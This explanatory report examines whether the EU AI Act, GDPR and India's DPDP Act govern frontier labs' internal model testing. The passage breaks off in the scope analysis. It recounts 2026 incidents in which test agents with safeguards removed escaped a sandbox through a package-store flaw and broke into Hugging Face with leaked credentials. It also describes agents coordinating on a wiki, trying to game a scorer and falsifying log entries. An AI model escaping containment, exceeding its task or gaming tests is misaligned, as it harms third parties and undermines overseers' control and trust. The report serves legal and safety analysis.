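# Whether the GDPR, the EU AI Act and India's DPDP Act cover the internal testing of frontier AI models

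## What internal testing is and which laws are in question

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers test them in-house before release, and often afterwards, to learn what the models can do and how they behave. In many of these tests the developer reduces or switches off safeguards that protect the public version. An "internal evaluation" is any such test that a developer or its contractor runs without offering the test version to customers. In 2026 several internal evaluations reached the computers of outside organisations, and lawyers and regulators disagreed about which law applied. The laws in question are the European Union's AI Act, its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act).

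### How a frontier model takes shape

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such a model. They first collect and clean the data, much of it from across the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers refine it by fine-tuning it on chosen datasets, or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters against harmful content, to make a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The AI Act also distinguishes between models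 and systems. Developers then deploy the system inside the company or to customers, and monitor and update it after release.

Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, and the stages of development overlap in practice. Testing may also be needed after release, because fine-tuning the model again or connecting it to new tools changes what the earlier tests measured. Even without such changes, results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evaluation gap".

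The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI follows the same pattern. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) presents it as a voluntary tool, drafted by 13 independent experts, that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Under the part on the most capable models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies that sign up run light, often automated evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They may define these points by elapsed time, training compute, development stage or who has access. They carry out a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and repeat it later under conditions that the Code lists.

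The stages overlap even more for agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard life-cycle stages so that its advice fits existing rules and standards, but acknowledges that agents blur the boundaries between development, validation and deployment. A law that treats work before and after release differently therefore divides a continuous activity.

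### Why developers relax safeguards

Post-training teaches a public model to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs to block some of what the refusals miss. These protections make the model's capabilities harder to measure. Suppose a model refuses 60 of the 100 tasks in a cybersecurity test and solves 30 of the other 40. It scores 30 per cent, although it solved three quarters of the tasks it attempted, and the developer still does not know how it would have done on the 60 it refused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, so an attacker might get the model to carry out tasks it refused in the test.

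The Code of Practice treats refusals as this kind of measurement error. The text on the Future of Life Institute's page lists them with software bugs among the things that can artificially lower an estimate of capability. Evaluators are to have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model that complies with any request, if the developer has one. They are also to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and to minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test. Developers must consider the security risks of such access and protect the evaluation accordingly. To evaluate the safeguards themselves, the developer instead leaves them on and attacks them to see whether they hold.

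A European code written for the purpose calls for testing models with refusals reduced, so running such a test is not in itself a sign of carelessness. It matters more which other safeguards separated the model from the outside world.

One example is ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) said in a statement of 21 July that it runs this evaluation without the classifiers that would normally stop a model from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because it wants to estimate "maximal" capability. According to the company's later technical report, the model works inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from both OpenAI's own infrastructure and the public internet. In its general form, the sandbox gives the model a command line, the Python programming language and a way to install software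 packages, while separate controls govern network access. Packages come from a store that OpenAI hosts internally, so the sandbox doesn't need to contact the internet for them.

With the classifiers off, safety depends mostly on containment, the measures that keep a model from affecting anything outside the test. Containment failed in July 2026, when models exploited a flaw in the package store and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

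Contractors also run such tests. In a notice on third-party cyber evaluations, OpenAI describes tests that outside partners ran with reduced safeguards, and some of these tests also went beyond their intended boundaries. A developer's duties may therefore depend on what happens on someone else's servers.

### Testing a model and putting it to work

Internal evaluation measures a model, whereas internal deployment uses it within the developer's own organisation to produce work such as code, legal drafts or research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes an internally deployed system as one that is functioning, performing tasks and generating value, but only within the organisation that created it.

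Companies can use a model internally long before they release it. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, and that some models may never be released. Internal uses range from small tasks in a personnel or legal department to developing the next generation of models.

Only the purpose distinguishes testing a model from working with it, because employees may do either with an unrestricted model. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often use helpful-only versions for ordinary research and development, where a model without restrictions is more useful to them. Such a model may also be able to read private code, change experimental code or launch training runs.

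Sometimes a company deploys a model internally both to use it and to test it. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which says the company deployed several snapshots of the model during late-stage training "for provisional internal use and evaluation". On Pistillo's reading, internal deployment could make the AI Act apply, while testing before that deployment arguably falls outside the Act. A developer would then have a reason to describe an ambiguous use as a test. Kwon and Casper stress that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which internal systems exist or how companies use them, so outsiders could hardly check that description.

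### The three laws

The AI Act is product law that developed from the EU's product-safety rules. It applies mainly when a model or system is placed on the market or a system is put into service. "Placing on the market" means first making a model or system available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, either to a deployer (a party that uses an AI system under its own authority) or for the provider's own use. The Act can apply to providers inside or outside the EU. It excludes research, testing and development before these events, but the limits of that exclusion are disputed.

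The EU AI Act places extra safety and security duties on providers of the most capable general models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers.

The EU AI Act applies in stages. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, the opening chapters, which contain the scope and definitions, have applied since 2 February 2025, apart from some later additions. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act's general date of application is 2 August 2026. Some duties for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.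 A July 2026 law-firm note on Mondaq says the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion came after those rules had started to apply, but a few weeks before the Commission could enforce them.

The GDPR, by contrast, applies to the processing of personal data, whether or not a model is on the market. It has applied since 25 May 2018. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, and processing is almost anything done with it, including collecting, storing, reading and deleting it. The main duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how the data is processed. According to the same Mondaq note, the GDPR defines a personal data breach by the security failure and its consequences for the data, so an AI agent can cause a breach without a human attacker.

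India's DPDP Act of 2023 has the same starting point, for personal data in digital form. Its equivalent of the controller is the "data fiduciary". The Act and its detailed rules take effect in three steps: immediately, after one year and after eighteen months. ELP's *Shaping India's Data Protection Regime* (2025), a law firm's briefing, gives 13 May 2027 as the date of the last step. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* (2025) counts from publication in the official gazette on 14 November 2025, which makes each step one day later. As of early October 2026, only the first step has taken effect. May 2027 is the scheduled date but may change, because the responsible ministry has proposed bringing some provisions forward, as Mondaq's *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline* reports.

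### Four test situations

The laws apply under different conditions, so the same test can fall under the GDPR but not the AI Act, or the reverse. Which laws apply depends on the status of the model, the data in the test and whether containment holds. Four situations cover the most important combinations.

1. A sealed test of an unreleased model on made-up data. The developer runs something like ExploitGym with invented companies, accounts and files, and nothing leaves the sandbox. The test material contains no personal data, though the model may have met a good deal of it in pre-training, which raises a separate question.

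2. A test of an unreleased model on real people's data. The sandbox holds, but the developer has filled it with, say, genuine customer emails, to see whether the model can write convincing fraudulent messages to the people in them.

3. An escaped test of an unreleased model. The model reaches systems outside the intended test environment and may there come across personal data that nobody chose to include. The developer may never have meant to release the model at all.

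4. An escaped test of a released model with safeguards relaxed. Customers already use the model, but the version in the test lacks protections that theirs has. Whether the test still concerns the product on the market, or something else, becomes part of the legal problem.

"Escaped" describes only where the activity ended up. A lawyer writing on Mondaq objects to the word because it suggests human intelligence or malice, when the models were given a puzzle and solved it in a way its setters had not foreseen. The objection is fair, and none of the four situations depends on a model's intent.

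A single evaluation can also involve two of these situations. The July test used GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so situations 3 and 4 arose in the same incident. The four situations leave open where the developer, its servers and the affected people are located, because each law has its own territorial rule and the result can change with location.

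## The tests that reached outside systems in 2026

The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the best documented of the 2026 cases. OpenAI, which ran the test, and Hugging Face, whose systems the models entered, each investigated and published their findings. OpenAI also let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. There is less evidence on the other cases, and in some it is uncertain whose models were responsible.

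### How the July test got out

OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own infrastructure. The benchmark's maintainers had no part in operating it there, according to the summary of Hugging Face's later timeline that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI, which developed the models, therefore also chose the test settings and controlled the environment, so no contractor's role complicates the question of responsibility.

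The earliest runs in the researchers' data began on the evening of 7 July. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. Many of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. The agents held these discussions in the internal package store, which they all shared and where they found a way to leave messages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

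The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the store. OpenAI's network controls blocked only direct connections to the internet. Once outside, the agents collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet. They used these credentials, along with weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, to get into its production systems.

Accounts of the agents' purpose differ slightly. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes an attempt to cheat by finding answers online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had found a way to produce the required answers within hours, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI had not implemented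 such a check. On both accounts, the agents targeted Hugging Face in order to pass a test.

The agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness in the target software. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on another company, but agents joined one despite identifying it in their reasoning as outside their task. Laws that depend on a person's intention may therefore apply differently from laws that depend on what a company failed to prevent.

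The independent investigation also has limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers say they noted any redactions that were important to their conclusions. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the records, and found that it sometimes made errors and adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. Around 7 per cent of the records contained small passages that agents had falsified. The approximate numbers of agents and messages are probably sound, but the detailed account of the agents' reasoning deserves more caution.

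### Which models took part, and whether they were on the market

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used OpenAI's internal research model and about 5 per cent used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July. The first test runs started about two days before that release, and the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems took place after it, from 11 to 13 July. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore counts as unreleased if the relevant date in law is the day a test begins, but not if it is the day of the harm.

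The research model carried out most of the activity, but the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model, is still significant because it accessed private data. OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models.

OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained, among other things, for persistence and for collaboration between agents. A small number of employees used it for internal research. In July OpenAI spoke of a more capable "pre-release" model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, but in its August report the company called it a prototype that was not intended for release. The change matters because the AI Act's testing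 exclusion concerns work done before a model reaches the market, and only the July description suggests that this one would. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's account of the model's status and did not examine whether it might have contributed to products indirectly, for instance by generating training data for other models.

OpenAI's report also describes a third model, but only in connection with OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents using this model, another internal-only one, found keys left over from the earlier activity and regained administrator access to the package store. The model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned model, but had different post-training. OpenAI said Astra itself was not involved, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

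### Which safeguards were missing

The models lacked the classifiers, OpenAI's production system prompts (standing instructions that accompany a user's request) and the "auto-review" system, in which another model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. GPT-5.6 Sol was not a helpful-only model, so in its case the protections OpenAI had removed were those around the model.

These differences seem to have mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and the software around it could reduce the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure by more than 99 per cent. It also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test versions, and nobody outside the company appears to have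 repeated the experiments. Wijk and colleagues did not test the classifiers but thought these would probably have blocked many of the actions. The evidence supports distinguishing the product from the test version, but it does not settle whether the law should treat them as different models.

### What the agents reached, and whether it included personal data

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They obtained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of computers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging platform. They proposed a change to the source code in one private repository, but it never reached production. Hugging Face reported in its *Security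 incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and that it had checked its published software and found it clean.

When it published that disclosure, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. According to its later timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The only customer records they read were "operational metadata" connected with search queries. OpenAI adds that the agents placed some of the private data they had retrieved in public Hugging Face repositories, where others could find it.

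These descriptions suggest that the agents encountered little personal data, but do not rule it out. A record of a search query may identify the person who made it. The credentials may also identify people, because a login token belongs to a particular account, which may belong to an identifiable person. On 10 July alone, one agent found 14 user credentials and shared them on the message board. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its own customers' data, but this statement does not cover the data of Hugging Face's users.

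Agents also used an account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", to keep credentials and attack files. They took over a customer's test application hosted by Modal, a cloud-computing company, and worked from there. Modal said its own platform remained secure. According to Dubach, OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. More organisations may therefore have a legal interest in the incident than its name suggests.

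### How long it lasted and who found it

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. This period is longer than the intrusion itself because the logs come from the application at Modal that the agents used as a base. According to OpenAI, an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The agents then went from one compromised process to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

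Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended those agents' runs, but they could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that sort security alerts, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about its own package store. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had seen both that account and the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. This attribution is unusually well supported because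 the two companies collected the matching evidence separately.

OpenAI connected its test with the intrusion a week after the intrusion had ended. That timing matters for any duty that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July, after Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing there was "no malicious intent", and adds that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

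### What OpenAI knew before July

Agents had misused the package store for two months before the intrusion. In May, during training runs, they began leaving notes for one another there, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

Also on 26 May, OpenAI's agents in a separate research run, which did have web access and was not a test of hacking ability, found six exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. The agents used the tokens to create a repository and a small application on Hugging Face's platform. This happened more than six weeks before the July intrusion, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected.

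Stronger signs came on 26 June, when agents in an ExploitGym evaluation obtained administrator credentials for the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI took it offline, limited what agents could do with it, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face began work that evening.

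Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. The earlier events make it harder to argue that a breach of containment was unforeseeable, at least after 26 June, but they do not show that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on another company.

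### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found in late August that AI agents had used the site as a message board. The agents traded answers to test questions there and discussed how to get around the limits of their environment.

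According to the chronology on Willison's weblog, the first test edits appeared on another wiki page on 11 May, and the first posts on DseWiki appeared on 24 May. A human moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and when the moderator began deleting pages, some agents created backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

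Published totals for the edits vary. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, which relays Reuters' reporting, gives more than 15,000, while ICT Business gives nearly 17,000. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* mentions 3,700 names that agents gave themselves, but the number of agents may be different, since one agent could use several names.

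The agents were probably OpenAI's, though this is less firmly established than in the Hugging Face case. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, as do many other organisations. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* relays a stronger claim from Reuters' sources, that OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks. OpenAI told Reuters that it would review the researchers' report once they published it, and denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) still described the agents as "believed to be OpenAI's" on 10 September, when volunteers were finding more sites that agents had used.

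Whether this was an escaped test depends on what the agents were allowed to do. According to Fortune (2026), they had permission to use the web, so unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they did not need to break out of a sandbox. But that permission may not have covered posting, which the restrictions were reportedly meant to prevent. If so, the agents exceeded the intended limits of the test without defeating the sandbox. The published descriptions of the posts concern test answers and technical tricks, and do not establish that personal data was involved. The site's language does not show where its server or users are, which a lawyer may need to find out to apply territorial rules.

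### RubyGems and the cases at other developers

Responsibility for a May incident at RubyGems, the public package registry for the Ruby programming language, is disputed. The incident is easy to confuse with part of the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a Ruby package against OpenAI's own package store. OpenAI's admission about July is not evidence of who was responsible in May, so a legal analysis of the RubyGems incident can only be conditional.

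Anthropic, Google and Meta have also had cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three affected organisations. These figures do not give a rate of escape, because several runs may have reached the same organisation. The cases at Google and Meta involved Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models. When a contractor operates a test, one company may hold the logs and control the network while another supplies the model and decides which safeguards to remove. The contract between them may determine who learns of an escape first. OpenAI has said that incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, were separate from the one at Hugging Face.

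The facts most relevant to the legal questions are available for three of the events.

| | Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face accounts, 26 May | DseWiki, May to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the activity | OpenAI, in-house | OpenAI, in-house | Probably OpenAI |
| Type of activity | Cybersecurity evaluation | Separate research run | Reportedly a timed test |
| Model and status | Internal research model, not intended for release; GPT-5.6 Sol, public from 9 July | Not named in OpenAI's account | Not established |
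| Safeguards and limits | No production classifiers, system prompts or auto-review; no direct internet access | Web access permitted | Web access permitted; posting reportedly not |
| What the agents reached | Production servers, credentials, private code and datasets; accounts at other services | Exposed user tokens, used to create a repository and an application | Public wiki pages |
| Personal data | Possible, through user credentials and search metadata | Possible, through user tokens | Not established |
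| Duration | 11 to 13 July at Hugging Face; preparations from 8 July | Activity reported on one day | 24 May to 2 July, with gaps |
| Who found it | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI identified its own models on 20 July | OpenAI described it in its August report | A moderator saw the posts in June; researchers linked them to AI agents in August |
| Strength of attribution | Confirmed by both companies | Confirmed by OpenAI | Probable, from cloud addresses and unnamed sources |

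## The main views on whether the law covers internal testing

Since OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models, politicians, officials and lawyers have disagreed about whether the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to testing. Some think existing law is enough, some think the Act leaves testing out on purpose, and some think there is a gap that lawmakers should close. A person can hold both of the last two views, believing that the Act does not cover testing but should.

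### Existing law is enough

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, including the risk of losing control of a model. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission considers these duties to apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main pre-training run until its retirement. On this argument, internal testing needs no separate rule because it falls between those two points. In mid-September, journalists asked about Anthropic head Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the development of frontier AI. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

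The European Commission also applies the EU AI Act's existing categories to agents, saying in its guidance that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

Other Commission statements rest on different grounds. In early September, the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays the Euronews report, quotes an unnamed Commission official: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if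 a model escapes and affects the EU market, and believed this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

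If the duties apply throughout a model's life, a provider could breach the Act through a careless test even if nothing escaped. On the unnamed official's account, the same test would matter only if containment failed and the EU market was affected. The two positions are consistent if the Commission believes the duties always apply but chooses to enforce them only after an escape. The Act's scope would then still be as wide as the lifecycle argument makes it.

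The official's argument also depends on facts the Commission was still collecting. According to Bloomberg, the Commission asked the companies in October whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Bot Mutiny cites Euronews as stating that the OpenAI incident affected EU customers, but Hugging Face's account does not state where the affected customers were.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who was a lead negotiator on the AI Act, also believes the legal powers exist. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require mitigation, and restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. He thinks the office lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. He wants clearer rules, backed by fines, to discourage irresponsible companies, but does not want to ban research.

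The staffing figures give his concern some support. The Next Web reported in July that the unit with the new powers had 36 people. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing the Associated Press, reported that the EU had added 38 staff to the AI Office. It is unclear whether those 38 are in addition to the 36.

In a letter before enforcement began, several civil-society groups also urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to set the tone for years. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

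Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is more cautious about what the powers can achieve. He considers restricting a model's access to the market one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another. In the July case, most of the attacking agents used a prototype that OpenAI said it never meant to release, so withdrawing it from the market would have achieved nothing. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, and specifying what regulators could demand, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed a safety problem.

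### The AI Act leaves testing out on purpose

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, argues most firmly for the opposing reading. Bot Mutiny reports that he told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. The Act's definition of putting into service supports his second point, because it refers to a system's intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to do anything at Hugging Face.

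Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, also reports that lawyers think the research exemption covers testing. She relies on the Euronews report, which her publication had not independently verified, so her article is not separate evidence of how many lawyers hold this view.

The exclusion is meant to protect research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a paper for AI researchers, makes part of this case, though its subject is wider than testing. It points to a commitment in the Act's preamble not to interfere with scientific research, and argues that the Act as drafted does not fully keep that commitment. Researchers commonly publish code and models alongside their papers on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The paper warns that this could make them liable under the same rules as Meta, Google or Anthropic, even though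 they lack the time, money and expertise to comply.

That is a good reason to exclude academic research, but a weaker one to exclude a frontier developer's internal tests. The paper uses the large companies as its example of who the rules were meant for. An academic group is also unlikely to train a model large enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, so it would rarely face the duties in dispute. The argument is stronger if reading the exclusion narrowly for large developers would also narrow it for everyone else.

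Supporters of the exclusion can also argue that it removes only the AI Act and leaves other laws in place. The Act's preamble requires research and development to follow recognised ethical standards and applicable EU law (text from the AI Act Explorer), and Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected (text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Outside Europe, Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

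This argument works better for compensating harm than for preventing it. A lawsuit after an intrusion may deter the next careless test, but it does not require anyone to check the containment beforehand. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees a problem even with compensation. He told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. With AI, he said, the question is whether that defence is enough or whether regulators should look at what the provider did to prevent the escape.

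A more moderate version of this view accepts that the EU AI Act excludes testing but holds that the exclusion ends when a developer deploys a system internally, which may happen well before public release. A legal memorandum summarised by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, takes this position and adds that the Act could apply to a foreign developer whose staff in the EU use the output of a system deployed abroad.

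### There is a gap to close

Scannell criticises the law as he reads it. He said it "never envisaged" agents escaping during testing, and told MLex that the Act is "not enough to regulate frontier AI models", particularly in cybersecurity. He also said the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Benifei and Soares both describe a power to restrict models, so that part of his criticism is open to dispute.

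Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify the exclusion first. He thinks the Act should be enough for frontier models, but would need updating if the exclusion turns out to cover escaped agents. He told MLex that the Commission's offer to assess incidents one by one "is not enough for legal certainty". He argues that the risk begins when the technology becomes available to its developer, which may be long before its public release.

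Gori describes the law as unsettled. He told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer is still testing. Product law focuses on when a product enters the market, but models have affected real systems before then, during testing.

Kwon and Casper give a more systematic account of what is missing, comparing the AI Act and its Code of Practice with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law. They wrote before the 2026 incidents and studied internal deployment rather than testing. They identify three gaps.

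The laws are not clear enough about whether internal use brings a model under them. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers internal deployment because it refers to a provider's "own use", but the boundaries remain untested. The California and New York laws require certain risk reviews before a company uses a model "extensively" inside the business, but neither law defines the word. A model is also difficult to classify when it does commercial work and contributes to research at the same time.

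A second gap concerns the timing of assessments. Many rules are written for a finished product that can be assessed once and reviewed later, whereas a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that is assessed in January, then fine-tuned daily and given new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company has nothing to disclose if it judged each change too small to matter. The EU's Code partly avoids this problem by linking reassessment to changes in capability, though the provider still decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case.

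The third gap is in what regulators know. To establish that a law applies, they may need to know how much computing power went into a model, what it can do and how the company uses it, but often they can demand this information only after establishing that the law applies. For a model that stays in-house, the AI Office would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes under the Code. The detailed reports, with evaluation results, are due when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

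Not all of these findings apply to testing, since Kwon and Casper read the testing exclusion as covering activity before any deployment. The finding about the lack of information applies most directly. A sealed test leaves no trace outside the company, and even when the July test escaped, Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not whose model was behind it. The timing problem also applies, because the intrusion came only about two weeks after the strong warning signs of late June, and a quarterly report could easily have arrived too late to help.

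Mondaq's *How Does The DPDP Act Regulate AI Training And Automated Decision-Making* lists evaluating a model with personal data among the activities that may fall under India's DPDP Act. The GDPR can also apply to such a test. It would therefore be hard to defend the claim that neither these two laws nor the EU AI Act covers internal testing, and nobody appears to have published it. If a sealed test uses only invented data and the AI Act's exclusion applies, it is more plausible that none of the three laws governs how well the developer contains the test. In India, the DPDP Act's main duties have also not yet taken effect.

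### The questions that divide the views

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. When does the AI Act begin to apply to a model: at the start of pre-training, when staff first use it for work, on release, or when an escaped test affects the EU market?
2. If a model is already on the market, do the provider's duties extend to internal tests of it, including tests with relaxed safeguards?
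3. Which escaped tests must a developer report, to whom, and how soon after it learns of them?
4. What does data-protection law add, especially when a model comes across personal data that the developer never chose to include?
5. Do computer-crime, liability and other laws deal adequately with whatever remains, and can they make developers contain a test properly before anything goes wrong?

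## Whether the AI Act leaves out testing before release

The AI Act governs a test only if the developer has done something that brings the model or system within the Act's scope and no exclusion applies. The debate since July has focused on the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8). The rules on scope matter just as much, because a test that the exclusion does not cover may still fall outside the Act.

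### How a model or system comes under the Act

Article 2(1) sets the scope. In the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, three of its entries could apply to the developer of a frontier model:

- Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based.
- Point (b) covers deployers that are established or located in the EU.
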